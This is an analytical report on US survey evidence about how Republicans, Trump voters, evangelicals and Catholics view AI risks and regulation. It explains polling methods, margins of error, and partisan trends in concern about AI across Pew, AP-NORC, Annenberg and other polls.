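# How religious and conservative Americans view the risks of AI: the survey evidence

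## Who is being polled, and how the polls measure them

American pollsters who ask about artificial intelligence (AI) often publish separate results for Republicans, Trump voters, evangelical Protestants, Catholics and regular churchgoers. These groups supplied much of the vote that returned Donald Trump to the presidency in 2024, and his administration has resisted slowing the development of AI. Many of his party's supporters nonetheless want stricter rules. In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 54% of Republicans said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI (release in The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) found the same month that 61% of Georgia Republicans wanted the government to do more, rather than leave companies to regulate themselves.

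Trump has taken a different line. On 13 September 2026, a day after Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down, Trump conceded a need for some regulation but gave no details. He blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the warnings and worried about losing America's lead over China (Associated Press, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, ABC News, 2026). Two months later he told leaders at a summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "globalist regulation" and anything that would "control and stifle" the technology (*US opposes globalist regulation of AI*, Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). The size of the gap between the president and his voters depends partly on whom pollsters count as his voters and what they ask them.

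### The policy dispute

No federal statute yet settles whether states may write their own AI rules. States enacted 131 AI laws in 2025, by the count of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The industry and the White House have sought preemption, meaning a federal law or order that stops states from regulating AI. One attempt failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut states with "onerous" AI laws off from part of a federal broadband fund. Six months later states were increasingly regulating AI anyway, according to ABC News'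 *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

The leading bill in the House, the FRONTIER Act, would in its original form have barred states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections, and by the end of that month Lori Trahan, a Democrat and one of the bill's two authors, was reworking it to override only state laws weaker than the federal one (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). A voter can favour strict AI rules and still prefer that Washington write them, so a poll that finds support for regulation does not by itself measure opinion on preemption.

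A separate campaign aims to stop work on superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would outperform humans at nearly all mental tasks. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can do so safely and the public strongly supports it. Like a pause, this prohibition would end once its conditions were met, whereas a ban has no built-in end. Pollsters have asked about both pauses and bans, and a person may well support one but not the other.

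### Republicans, Trump voters and the MAGA movement

In most polls, a Republican is someone who names that party when asked by an interviewer or an online form. Pollsters usually ask people who call themselves independent which party they lean towards, and then decide whether to count these "leaners" with that party. Including leaners makes the Republican group larger, but less attached to the party and less certain to vote. In a national poll of April 2026, Marquette Law School counted 330 Republicans without leaners and 414 with them, while the number of independents fell from 344 to 149 once leaners were counted with the parties they leaned towards. Of the 84 people who leaned Republican, 74% would have voted for the party's candidate for the House of Representatives and 43% were absolutely certain to vote, compared with 92% and 60% of those who called themselves Republicans outright.

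Trump voters are people who say they voted for Trump, usually in 2024. Some are independents, and some Republicans stayed at home or chose another candidate. Party is also an imperfect guide to people's feelings about the president, since 22% of Republicans, including leaners, disapproved of his job performance in Marquette's poll.

MAGA voters are Trump voters who tell pollsters they identify with the movement named after his slogan, "Make America Great Again". Some pollsters ask Trump voters and others ask Republicans, so their percentages have different bases. ABC News and its partners ask Republicans, and about six in ten identified as MAGA in October 2026. A split with the White House is easiest to imagine among the other Republicans, whose views are hidden in a single Republican average.

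Political scientists use "populist attitudes" to mean the view that a self-serving elite stands against ordinary people. They measure these attitudes by reading out set statements and adding up how strongly each person agrees. A typical statement is that the people, rather than politicians, should make the most important decisions. The scale is separate from party or vote, so Democrats can score high and loyal Republicans low. This makes it useful for studying opinion about AI, because the developers are among the richest companies in the country and a voter might distrust them without any interest in the technical risks.

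### Who counts as evangelical

Religious groups are harder to define, and evangelicals are the hardest. Many pollsters count anyone who says yes when asked whether they are a "born-again or evangelical" Christian. Others go by denomination and count members of churches that scholars class as evangelical. The two methods give different results even within one survey. In the 2014 Religious Landscape Study by Pew Research Center, a non-partisan research organisation, 35% of Americans accepted the label but only 25% belonged to evangelical churches, as Lifeway (2015) noted. Pew's next study, with more than 36,000 respondents, put evangelicals at 23% of adults, according to Christianity Today's *Who Are Evangelicals?* (2025). That is close to the 2014 figure for church membership and far below the 2014 figure for self-description.

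Lifeway Research, which belongs to the Southern Baptist publisher Lifeway Christian Resources, developed a third method with the National Association of Evangelicals. It ignores both label and church and tests belief. Respondents read or hear four statements:

1. The Bible is the highest authority for what they believe.
2. It is very important to them personally to encourage non-Christians to trust Jesus Christ as their saviour.
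3. Jesus's death on the cross is the only sacrifice that could remove the penalty of their sin.
4. Only those who trust in Jesus alone receive God's free gift of eternal salvation.

Respondents rate each of four statements on a four-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", with no neutral option. Researchers count only those who strongly agree with all four as evangelical by belief.

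The test is deliberately strict. In a telephone survey of 1,000 Americans, Lifeway Research (2015) found that between 65% and 73% agreed at least somewhat with each statement. Ed Stetzer, then Lifeway Research's executive director, explained that too many people want to affirm evangelical beliefs, so a lenient test would classify most of the country as evangelical. Between 48% and 58% strongly agreed with each statement, and 30% strongly agreed with all four. If the four answers had been unrelated, only about 7% would have done so, which supports Lifeway's claim that the statements form a single set of beliefs. The share fell to 26% when Lifeway also required people to name Christianity as their religion, because some who strongly agreed with all four statements did not call themselves Christian.

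Defining evangelicals by belief picks out different people than defining them by self-description. Among Protestants who called themselves evangelical in 2015, only 59% passed the belief test. Two years later, 45% of all self-described evangelicals passed (Maule 2017, *Many Who Identify As Evangelical Do Not Hold Mainline Evangelical Beliefs*). Some people who pass the test don't call themselves evangelical, and race accounts for much of this mismatch. Of the Americans who passed in 2015, 79% of Hispanics and 62% of whites called themselves evangelical, but only 25% of African Americans did. As a result, the two groups have different racial make-ups. According to Lifeway's figures in Influence Magazine, 70% of self-described evangelicals were white, compared with just over half of evangelicals by belief, nearly a quarter of whom were Black.

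In Marquette's April 2026 poll, 53% of white respondents and 12% of Black respondents would have voted for the Republican candidate for the House. Identifying evangelicals by the label tends to produce a whiter and more Republican group than identifying them by belief, and any difference between the two groups' views of AI may come from their racial and political makeup alone.

The same test can produce different counts in different surveys. Christianity Today (2017) reported that 15% of Americans held evangelical beliefs in 2017, based on the same four statements, half the 2015 share. That drop is far larger than the earlier survey's margin of error of ±3.7 points. Views on the authority of the Bible do not usually change that fast, so the difference more likely comes from how Lifeway ran the two surveys. Stricter definitions produce even smaller counts. The Cultural Research Center at Arizona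 Christian University used a January 2024 survey of 2,000 adults to estimate that 10% of adults are evangelical, compared with the 25% to 40% that it said other researchers usually cite, according to The Christian Post.

White evangelical Protestants, the group that appears most often in political polling, are respondents who identify as white and Protestant and say yes to "born-again or evangelical". This definition excludes Black and Hispanic evangelicals, and Catholics who call themselves born again. Marquette's "born-again Protestants" are a broader category that includes all races. They favored Republicans over Democrats in the vote for the House by 63% to 25%.

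### Catholics, churchgoers and practising Christians

Polls usually count as Catholic anyone who names Catholicism as their religion, whether or not they go to Mass. In Marquette's poll, Catholics preferred the Republican candidate by 52% to 36%, a narrower margin than among born-again Protestants. Pollsters often also ask about attendance, because Catholics who go to Mass every week are more likely to hear a bishop's letter on AI than those who never go.

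Polls also differ in what they count as regular attendance. Lifeway Research's surveys of churchgoers include Protestants who attend at least once a month. In Marquette's sample, 326 people of all faiths attend at least monthly, and 259 attend at least weekly. Barna Group, a Christian research company, defines "practising Christians" as those who attend church regularly and call their faith very important in their lives. The category includes Catholics and Protestants, evangelical or not, but leaves out self-described evangelicals who rarely go to church. Barna's exact wording is worth checking in each report before comparing its figures with Lifeway's.

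### Worry, rules and a halt

Pollsters have asked these groups about three things: whether AI worries them, whether government should regulate it, and whether work on superintelligence should stop. An answer to one does not predict the others well. For example, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% of respondents in Politico's September 2026 poll saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they divided over whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries to reduce that risk.

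Pollsters measure concern about AI with different questions, such as whether AI is good or bad for society, whether it makes people more worried than excited, or how likely they think a given harm is. In the October poll by ABC News and its partners, 55% of Republicans saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make decisions without AI, and 24% saw a high risk of human extinction. A headline about Republican concern could accurately use either number. Lifeway Research asked churchgoers a narrower question, whether AI's influence on Christianity concerned them, and someone untroubled by AI at work could easily say yes.

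Questions about regulation give respondents different choices. The Georgia voters chose between more government regulation and companies regulating themselves, which makes government the obvious choice for anyone who distrusts technology companies. ABC News asked whether the government was doing too much, too little or about the right amount, and the answer depends partly on how much a person believes it already does.

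Polls about halting superintelligence are hard to interpret, mostly because of the word itself. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported in October that more than half of US voters in one study opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Few respondents will know the technical meaning of the term, so their answers depend heavily on the definition the pollster supplies. The Trump administration has since made "super intelligence" its preferred name for AI in general. Republicans who have picked up that usage may think a question about banning superintelligence is about banning chatbots.

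### How pollsters find respondents

A probability panel is a survey panel whose members the pollster recruited at random. To build its own panel, Pew Research Center draws a random sample of households from the US Postal Service's list of addresses, which covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, and mails each one a letter with a small payment. Only the adult with the next birthday may join. Members then answer surveys online, or by telephone if they prefer. Pew weights the answers, counting people from under-represented groups more heavily so that the sample matches the population on known characteristics.

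Few people accept Pew's invitation to join its panel. In its April 2026 survey, 95% of the panel members Pew contacted took part, but the cumulative response rate, which also counts everyone who declined to join or later dropped out, was 3%. Members are still selected at random, which is the main advantage over panels that people volunteer for. General surveys often include too few churchgoers to learn much about them, so Pew also sampled extra Catholics, white evangelicals and Black Protestants who attend church monthly, and then weighted them back to their true share.

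An opt-in panel consists of volunteers, often people who signed up to take surveys for small rewards. Pollsters set quotas and weight the results to resemble the population. This method is fast and cheap, and it suits polls that need many members of a small group. But weighting can correct only for characteristics the pollster measures. If people who join survey websites are also more comfortable with technology, matching the panel on age, race and education will not remove that difference, which is a serious concern for questions about AI.

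Survey methodology notes often show what kind of sample a pollster used, though sometimes only on a close reading. For *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence*, Lifeway Research surveyed 1,200 people online in September 2025, using quotas to balance a sample from a "national pre-recruited panel". It gives a margin of ±3.2 points for the sampling error "from the panel". Read literally, that margin covers only the difference between the 1,200 and the panel, not how well the panel represents American churchgoers.

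Pollsters also decide whether to interview all adults, registered voters or likely voters. In Marquette's April 2026 sample, 781 of 964 adults were registered, and 68% of those said they were absolutely certain to vote in November, compared with 5% of the unregistered. Each firm has its own method for estimating who is likely to vote. The University of Georgia, which conducted the poll for the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, counted people as likely voters if they had voted in at least one of three recent elections, said they were currently registered, and said they would definitely or probably vote. Samples of all adults better represent the public, but likely voters' answers are a better guide to electoral pressure on politicians.

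News organisations, universities, Christian publishers, technology companies and campaign groups have all commissioned polls on AI. Even if the pollster falsifies nothing, a sponsor with a cause can choose the wording, put alarming or reassuring questions first, and publish only the results it likes. The best protection is a full questionnaire in the order people answered it, and a commissioned poll that includes this deserves more trust than a neutral-looking poll that doesn't.

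### Margins of error in small groups

The margin of error that newspapers print applies to the whole sample. For a subgroup it is larger, and the standard formula at the 95% confidence level is

margin = 1.96 × √(d × p(1−p)/n)

Here n is the number of people in the subgroup and p is the share who gave a particular answer, written as a decimal. The design effect, d, accounts for the precision lost to weighting; it is 1 for a simple random sample and usually higher in practice. The margin of error is widest when p is 0.5.

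Marquette's April 2026 poll included 250 born-again Protestants and 170 Catholics. With d = 1 and p = 50%, the margin is about ±6 points for the born-again Protestants and about ±7.5 for the Catholics. The margin for the difference between the two groups is √(6.2² + 7.5²), or about 9.7 points. If 55% of the Protestants and 47% of the Catholics called AI a threat, the eight-point difference could easily be chance, because it is smaller than that margin.

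Real polls do worse than this, because d is rarely 1. A reader can work it out backwards from the published margin. Pew's ±1.9 points for 3,592 people implies a design effect of about 1.35. *Trump and AI*, a poll of 1,007 likely voters on web panels in September 2026, carries a margin of ±4.0, which implies about 1.7. The Georgia poll's ±3.1 for 1,000 people is exactly what the formula gives with d = 1, so that margin apparently makes no allowance for weighting. Applying these values to Marquette's groups gives the following margins, in percentage points:

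| Group | People | d = 1 | d = 1.35 | d = 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 964 | ±3.2 | ±3.7 | ±4.1 |
| Republicans with leaners | 414 | ±4.8 | ±5.6 | ±6.3 |
| Born-again Protestants | 250 | ±6.2 | ±7.2 | ±8.1 |
| Catholics | 170 | ±7.5 | ±8.7 | ±9.8 |
| People who attend services more than once a week | 76 | ±11.2 | ±13.1 | ±14.7 |
| Gap needed between born-again Protestants and Catholics | | 9.7 | 11.3 | 12.7 |

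These are approximations. Marquette's group sizes are weighted counts, so the number of people it interviewed in each group may differ, and the design effect within a subgroup may differ from that of the full sample. The formula is even less reliable for an opt-in panel because it assumes random selection. It accounts for chance variation in which volunteers are sampled, but not for the ways volunteers differ from other people.

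Breaking results into many subgroups also raises the chance of finding a difference that isn't real. Marquette's tables split a single question into 50 rows, by sex, age, income, party, religion and so on. At the 95% confidence level, about one in twenty comparisons between groups that don't differ will still show a statistically significant difference, and someone who makes twenty independent comparisons of this kind has a 64% chance of finding at least one. A surprising figure for Catholics or weekly churchgoers in one poll is best treated as tentative until a second poll repeats it.

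## Republican concern about AI in repeated national surveys

Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked comparable samples the same question about AI since 2021, which makes it possible to track whether Republicans are becoming more or less worried. Pew asks members of its panel whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. It varies the order of the first two answers and always puts the mixed one last, according to the questionnaire published with its latest results (Pew Research Center, 2026). The 2021 version opened with a sentence explaining that AI programs learn tasks people usually do. Pew had dropped this introduction by the next survey and got the same party figures, so the introduction probably made little difference.

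Pew counts leaners with the party they lean towards. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) gives the percentages for every survey so far:

| Survey | Republicans more concerned | Democrats more concerned | Republicans minus Democrats | Republicans equally concerned and excited | Republicans more excited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 45 | 31 | +14 | 40 | 14 |
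| December 2022 | 45 | 31 | +14 | 41 | 13 |
| July–August 2023 | 59 | 46 | +13 | 31 | 9 |
| August 2024 | 55 | 46 | +9 | 35 | 10 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 51 | −1 | 39 | 11 |
| June 2026 | 49 | 56 | −7 | 40 | 10 |

Between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, soon after the chatbot ChatGPT reached the public, concern about AI rose 14 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats. Republican concern fell in every later survey, while Democratic concern stayed at 46% for a year and then rose by five points a year. By June 2025 the Republican figure had dropped nine points and the parties were level, as Pew Research Center reported in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). A year later Democrats were clearly the more worried party for the first time.

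Pew's samples were large by polling standards, with 5,023 adults in June 2025 and 3,488 in June 2026, when the margin of error was ±1.8 points. If each party supplied about 1,700 of the 2026 respondents, the margin on the difference between them was roughly 3.6 points, so chance would not easily produce that year's seven-point gap. The one-point gap in 2025 and the one-point fall among Republicans over the following year are both too small to distinguish from chance.

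Almost all of the decline in Republican concern since 2023 was a shift to mixed feelings. The share of Republicans who felt equally concerned and excited rose from 31% to 40%, while the share who were more excited than concerned rose from 9% to 10%. Republican concern in 2026 was still four points above its 2021 level.

Between 2023 and 2026, concern about AI fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans and rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats. Pew found no significant change among moderate and liberal Republicans, or among moderate and conservative Democrats.

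### Jobs and confidence in government

Republicans were about as likely to expect AI to reduce jobs in 2026 as in 2024. In August 2024 and June 2026, Pew asked whether AI would lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference in the United States over the next 20 years. The share of Republicans expecting fewer jobs was 70% in the first survey and 68% in the second, while the share of Democrats rose from 58% to 75%. In February 2026, four months before the second survey, Trump told NBC News that people had once said the internet would kill jobs too, a remark quoted in Newsmax's *Poll* (2026).

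Confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI has followed the change of president much more closely. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 adults from February 2026 that repeated two questions from 2024. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) tabulates the answers. Between the two surveys, the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively fell from 70% to 61%, while the Democratic share rose from 54% to 74%. The share who doubted that American companies would develop AI responsibly fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats.

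Pew had found the same pattern in a survey of 3,605 adults in March 2025, two months after Trump's inauguration. In that survey, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while a third of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. Republicans may worry less about AI because they trust the people now in charge of it, though six in ten of them lacked confidence in the government even with their own party running it.

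### The Annenberg, Quinnipiac and Reuters/Ipsos surveys

The Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, interviewed a probability panel twice in 2026. The first wave, from 17 February to 20 March, had 1,330 respondents, and the second, from 16 June to 19 July, had 1,320. Annenberg counts leaners as partisans and takes party from an earlier interview, so the Republicans in the two waves are largely the same people. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives these results for its roughly 510 Republicans and 650 Democrats:

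| Answer | Republicans, Feb–March | Republicans, June–July | Democrats, Feb–March | Democrats, June–July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US over the next ten years will be negative | 38 | 36 | 45 | 41 |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 53 | 58 | 77 | 80 |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 39 | 54 | 57 | 69 |

With Annenberg's design effect of 1.67, the margin of error for the Republican group in one wave is about ±5.6 points. The two-point dip in pessimism is well within that, and the five-point rise in demand for regulation may be too. Opposition to data centres clearly grew, by 15 points among Republicans in four months. People can see a data centre being built near their town and may blame it for their electricity bill, so their opinion of it can change quickly while their general view of AI stays the same.

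Quinnipiac University polls by telephone, using live interviewers and randomly dialled numbers. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) compares a survey of 1,397 adults on 19–23 March 2026 with one from April 2025. Between the two polls, the share of Americans who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. The share expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%, and the share who said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% to 74%.

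Quinnipiac's release makes these comparisons only for the whole country, so they don't show how much of the rise occurred among Republicans. In 2026, 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI and another 50% were somewhat concerned, compared with 49% and 40% of Democrats. Among Republicans, 52% expected AI to do more harm than good in daily life, as did 59% of Democrats. The share who said the government was doing too little to regulate AI was 59% among Republicans and 88% among Democrats.

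The news agency Reuters and the polling company Ipsos have asked about AI several times, though not always with the same question. In May 2023, 61% of Americans believed that AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). In August 2025, 67% of 4,446 adults on Ipsos's probability panel expected AI to have unpredictable consequences that people would ultimately be unable to control. These two figures don't show that concern rose, because losing control of a technology is a much milder prospect than the end of civilisation. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) also reports that 68% wanted regulation to ensure public safety, including majorities in both parties, but it gives no party figures.

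In a June 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans worried that AI would cost someone in their household a job (The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026)). The poll sampled 4,531 people, with margins of error of ±2.7 points for Democrats and ±2.6 for Republicans (Ipsos, 2026), so the 14-point gap is larger than sampling error would explain.

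Fox News samples from voter files rather than a panel. Its December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters found 63% extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points from two years earlier. Worry rose ten points among Democrats and eleven among independents, and Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* does not list Republicans among the groups with notable increases. This fits the recent part of Pew's series, in which most of the change was among Democrats.

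### Gaps of five points and gaps of 22

The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) found a much wider split between Republicans and Democrats than Pew had in June 2026. It interviewed 2,140 adults from its probability panel on 24–28 September and asked about the pace of AI development. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reported that 64% of adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27% called the pace "about right" and 8% "too slow". The share saying "too fast" was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans.

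A 22-point difference is too large to come from sampling error in a poll of that size. Even with only 700 respondents from each party and a design effect of 1.7, the margin of error on the difference would be under seven points.

AP-NORC's poll also found that about eight in ten Americans considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and as many said the same about protecting workers (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both parties held both views. Republicans gave more weight than Democrats to economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats gave more to limiting environmental harm.

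In other 2026 polls, the gap between Republicans and Democrats ranged from five to 29 points. YouGov, which uses an opt-in panel, regularly asks about AI in its polls with *The Economist*. YouGov (2026) reported in early June that 66% of Republicans and 71% of Democrats thought AI was advancing too quickly. In mid-September, 29% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats told YouGov that the risks of AI were "very serious" (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). The table orders the results by the size of the gap.

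| Poll, 2026 | Answer | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | AI is advancing too quickly | 66 | 71 | 5 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | AI's impact on the US will be negative | 36 | 41 | 5 |
| Pew Research Center, 22–28 June | More concerned than excited | 49 | 56 | 7 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, 19–23 March | More harm than good in daily life | 52 | 59 | 7 |
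| Quinnipiac University Poll, 19–23 March | Very or somewhat concerned | 78 | 89 | 11 |
| Reuters/Ipsos, 3–8 June | Worried about jobs in own household | 47 | 61 | 14 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, 19–23 March | Very concerned | 28 | 49 | 21 |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | AI is developing too fast | 54 | 76 | 22 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 58 | 80 | 22 |
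| NBC News, 27 February–3 March | Negative feelings about AI | 33 | 56 | 23 |
| YouGov, 18–21 September | Risks of AI are very serious | 29 | 53 | 24 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, 19–23 March | Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 59 | 88 | 29 |

Question wording alone can produce a wide gap between the parties. Quinnipiac asked the same people all three of its questions in the table over the same five days, and the gap ranged from seven points to 29, so changes in opinion over time cannot explain the difference. Some of the variation comes from how strongly people feel. Most people in both parties are concerned, but concerned Democrats are far more likely to say "very", so the gap is about twice as wide when a pollster reports only the strongest answer as when it combines both levels of concern. Questions about what government has done also draw on people's opinion of the government,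 and these produced two of the widest gaps in the table.

Poll results also depend on which answers are offered. In a late-winter NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, 33% of Republicans were positive about AI, 33% were negative, and the rest had no clear feeling either way. In April, 53% of Republicans told Fox News they had a favourable opinion of AI (Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). Only 3% of all voters in the Fox poll gave neither a favourable nor an unfavourable answer, so Republicans with no strong view had to choose a side, and most of them seem to have leaned favourable.

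Even similar questions can produce different results. In Annenberg's first wave, 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans worried about losing their job or having their hours cut because of AI. In a Quinnipiac poll the same month, 24% of employed Democrats and 26% of employed Republicans were at least somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete. Quinnipiac's party figures are rough because it had only 800 employed respondents across all parties, but an 18-point gap in one poll and almost none in the other is hard to explain by chance alone.

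The type of question does not explain the AP-NORC result, because YouGov had asked almost the same question four months earlier and found a partisan gap of five points. National opinion was nearly identical in the two polls, at 65% and 64%, but in AP-NORC's September poll the Republican figure was 12 points lower and the Democratic figure five points higher.

Two technical explanations for the lower Republican figure can be ruled out. The three answers in AP-NORC's poll add up to 99%, compared with 88% in YouGov's, so AP-NORC evidently gave people little chance to say they were unsure. But removing that option moves unsure people into the other answers, which could have raised the Republican share saying "too fast" but not lowered it. Counting leaners as Republicans would not explain the gap either, since 59% of all independents in YouGov's poll said "too fast", and adding some of them to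 a group at 66% could lower its share by only a few points.

Three possible explanations remain. YouGov's volunteers may differ from AP-NORC's randomly recruited members in ways that weighting does not correct. Small differences in wording, or in what came earlier in the interview, may have affected answers; YouGov's national figure fell from 71% to 65% in three weeks in May when it asked "a similar question". Republicans may also have changed their minds over the summer. None of these pollsters asked Republicans an identical question in both June and late September, so the data do not show how much each factor contributed.

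Surveys from earlier in the year suggest that the parties were not drifting steadily apart. Between Annenberg's two waves, the partisan gap went from seven points to five on AI's impact and from 24 to 22 on regulation. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) compared its latest national survey with one from 2022 and concluded that AI was "not a polarized issue", although the parties differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. If the parties did diverge sharply in 2026, they did so after mid-July.

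### Reactions to Trump

Trump replied to Amodei on 13 September, eleven days before AP-NORC began interviewing. Political scientists call such a statement an elite cue, because people who trust a leader use his position to form their own. If Republicans had taken their cue from Trump, their concern should have dropped after his reply, most of all among his firmest supporters.

Pew's series supports this only in part. Concern fell among conservative Republicans but not among moderates, as would be expected from an elite cue. The timing fits less well. Four points of the ten-point fall in Republican concern came by August 2024, when Joe Biden was president. Another five came between then and June 2025, a period that included the election and Trump's first months back in office. Over the following year, when Trump signed the order against state AI laws and his administration pressed Congress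 for preemption, Republican concern fell by only one point. Annenberg's Republicans were if anything more inclined to want regulation in the summer of 2026 than in the spring, although Trump was asking for the opposite.

The timing better fits a Democratic reaction against Trump. Democratic concern on Pew's question was 46% in both 2023 and 2024 and began to rise only after he won. Lack of confidence in the government's handling of AI rose by 20 points in the same period. Liberal Democrats, the group least sympathetic to the president, moved most. Democrats account for five of the six points by which the partisan gap in Pew's series shifted between June 2025 and June 2026.

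Age could also explain the same rise. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that concern among adults under 30 rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, while among people over 65 it was 59% in both years. Young adults lean Democratic, so some of what looks like a partisan reaction could be young people worrying about finding work. Pew would need to publish results by party within each age group to distinguish the two explanations.

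AI becomes a more partisan subject when a question names Trump. In its first wave, Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, his 2024 opponent, would have done a better or worse job than Trump on eight issues. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said better (Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026)). That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy, but it was nine times the gap among the same respondents on whether AI would harm the country. Annenberg read the result as a sign that AI was not yet a settled party issue. The result also shows how much the partisan gap on AI could grow if voters come to hear a question about AI as a question about the president.

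The surveys make it possible to separate the effect of question wording from a change in opinion, and to see which party moved in Pew's series. But Trump returned to office in the same years that AI spread through offices and schools, so the surveys don't show whether people were reacting to him or to AI itself. To separate the two, a pollster would have to mention Trump's position on AI to a random half of respondents and not to the rest.

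### Averages and individuals

On Pew's question, Republican concern rose steeply when chatbots arrived, fell most of the way back over two years, and has stayed at about half the party since June 2025. Annenberg's figures for 2026 are similarly flat. AP-NORC's September poll may show the start of a decline, or its result may be due to a different question. Another round of either Pew's or AP-NORC's question would help determine which.

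Pew's published figures describe each year's Republicans as a group and do not follow individuals. The average can stay flat while many Republicans change their minds, because those who become worried offset those who stop worrying. It can also move when nobody changes their mind, because people join and leave the party. If no one's opinion had changed since 2023, about a fifth of Republicans, all of them more concerned than excited about AI, would have had to leave the party for the share who are more concerned to fall from 59% to 49%. That is too many to explain the whole drop, but a smaller number of departures, or an influx of new Republicans who are less worried about technology, could account for some of it.

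Annenberg interviewed the same 1,241 people in both waves, 93% of the first sample, and measured how closely each person's two answers agreed. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 would mean that the first answer did not help predict the second. The correlation was 0.64 for opinions about AI's impact on the country and 0.55 for opinions about data centres. It was 0.66 for how often people said they used AI, so opinions about AI's impact were about as stable as reported use.

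To see what 0.64 means, imagine that opinion forms a bell curve and divide the public down the middle into a more pessimistic and a more optimistic half. The share of people who are in the same half both times is

share = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where r is the correlation. For r = 0.64 this gives 72%. More than a quarter of people would have crossed the middle in four months, in one direction or the other, while the national share expecting a negative impact fell by only about two points. Among the re-interviewed the average change was 1.4 points, with a confidence interval from −5.1 to +2.3, so Annenberg could not rule out no net change at all.

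Not everyone whose answer changed had changed their mind. Someone who hesitates between "equally positive and negative" and "somewhat negative" may pick one in March and the other in July without having thought about AI in between. Two interviews cannot distinguish this wavering from a real change of opinion. A third would help, because wavering changes about as many answers over a short interval as over a long one, while real changes accumulate.

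Annenberg published these correlations only for the whole panel, not by party, so it is unknown whether individual Republicans' views are more or less stable than other people's. With about 510 Republicans in the first wave and a 93% return rate, roughly 475 should have answered twice. That is enough for a usable estimate, which Annenberg could calculate from its existing interviews.

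## What Republican and Trump voters say about regulating AI

Majorities of Republicans say in polls that the government does too little to regulate AI, but that answer doesn't show which rules they want or who they think should write them. Advocacy groups and news organisations have paid for polls with more specific questions, about compulsory safety tests, whether regulation would hold back innovation, and whether states should be able to pass their own AI laws. Several of the advocacy groups were lobbying on the same issues at the time.

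### Regulating business and regulating AI

Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, polled 2,257 likely voters on web panels on 24–25 November 2025. Its *National AI Toplines* (2025) lists the questions in order with results by party but does not name the firm that ran the poll. One question asked whether people worried more that the US government would regulate AI too little or too much. The next asked the same about government regulation of business in general.

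| More worried that government will regulate | Republicans, on business | Republicans, on AI | Democrats, on business | Democrats, on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too much | 61 | 24 | 27 | 20 |
| Not enough | 25 | 62 | 65 | 71 |
| Not sure | 14 | 14 | 8 | 9 |

Republicans' answers about AI were almost exactly the reverse of their answers about business. The share of Republicans who feared too little regulation was 37 points higher for AI than for business, while among Democrats it was six points higher. The gap between the parties was 40 points for business and nine for AI.

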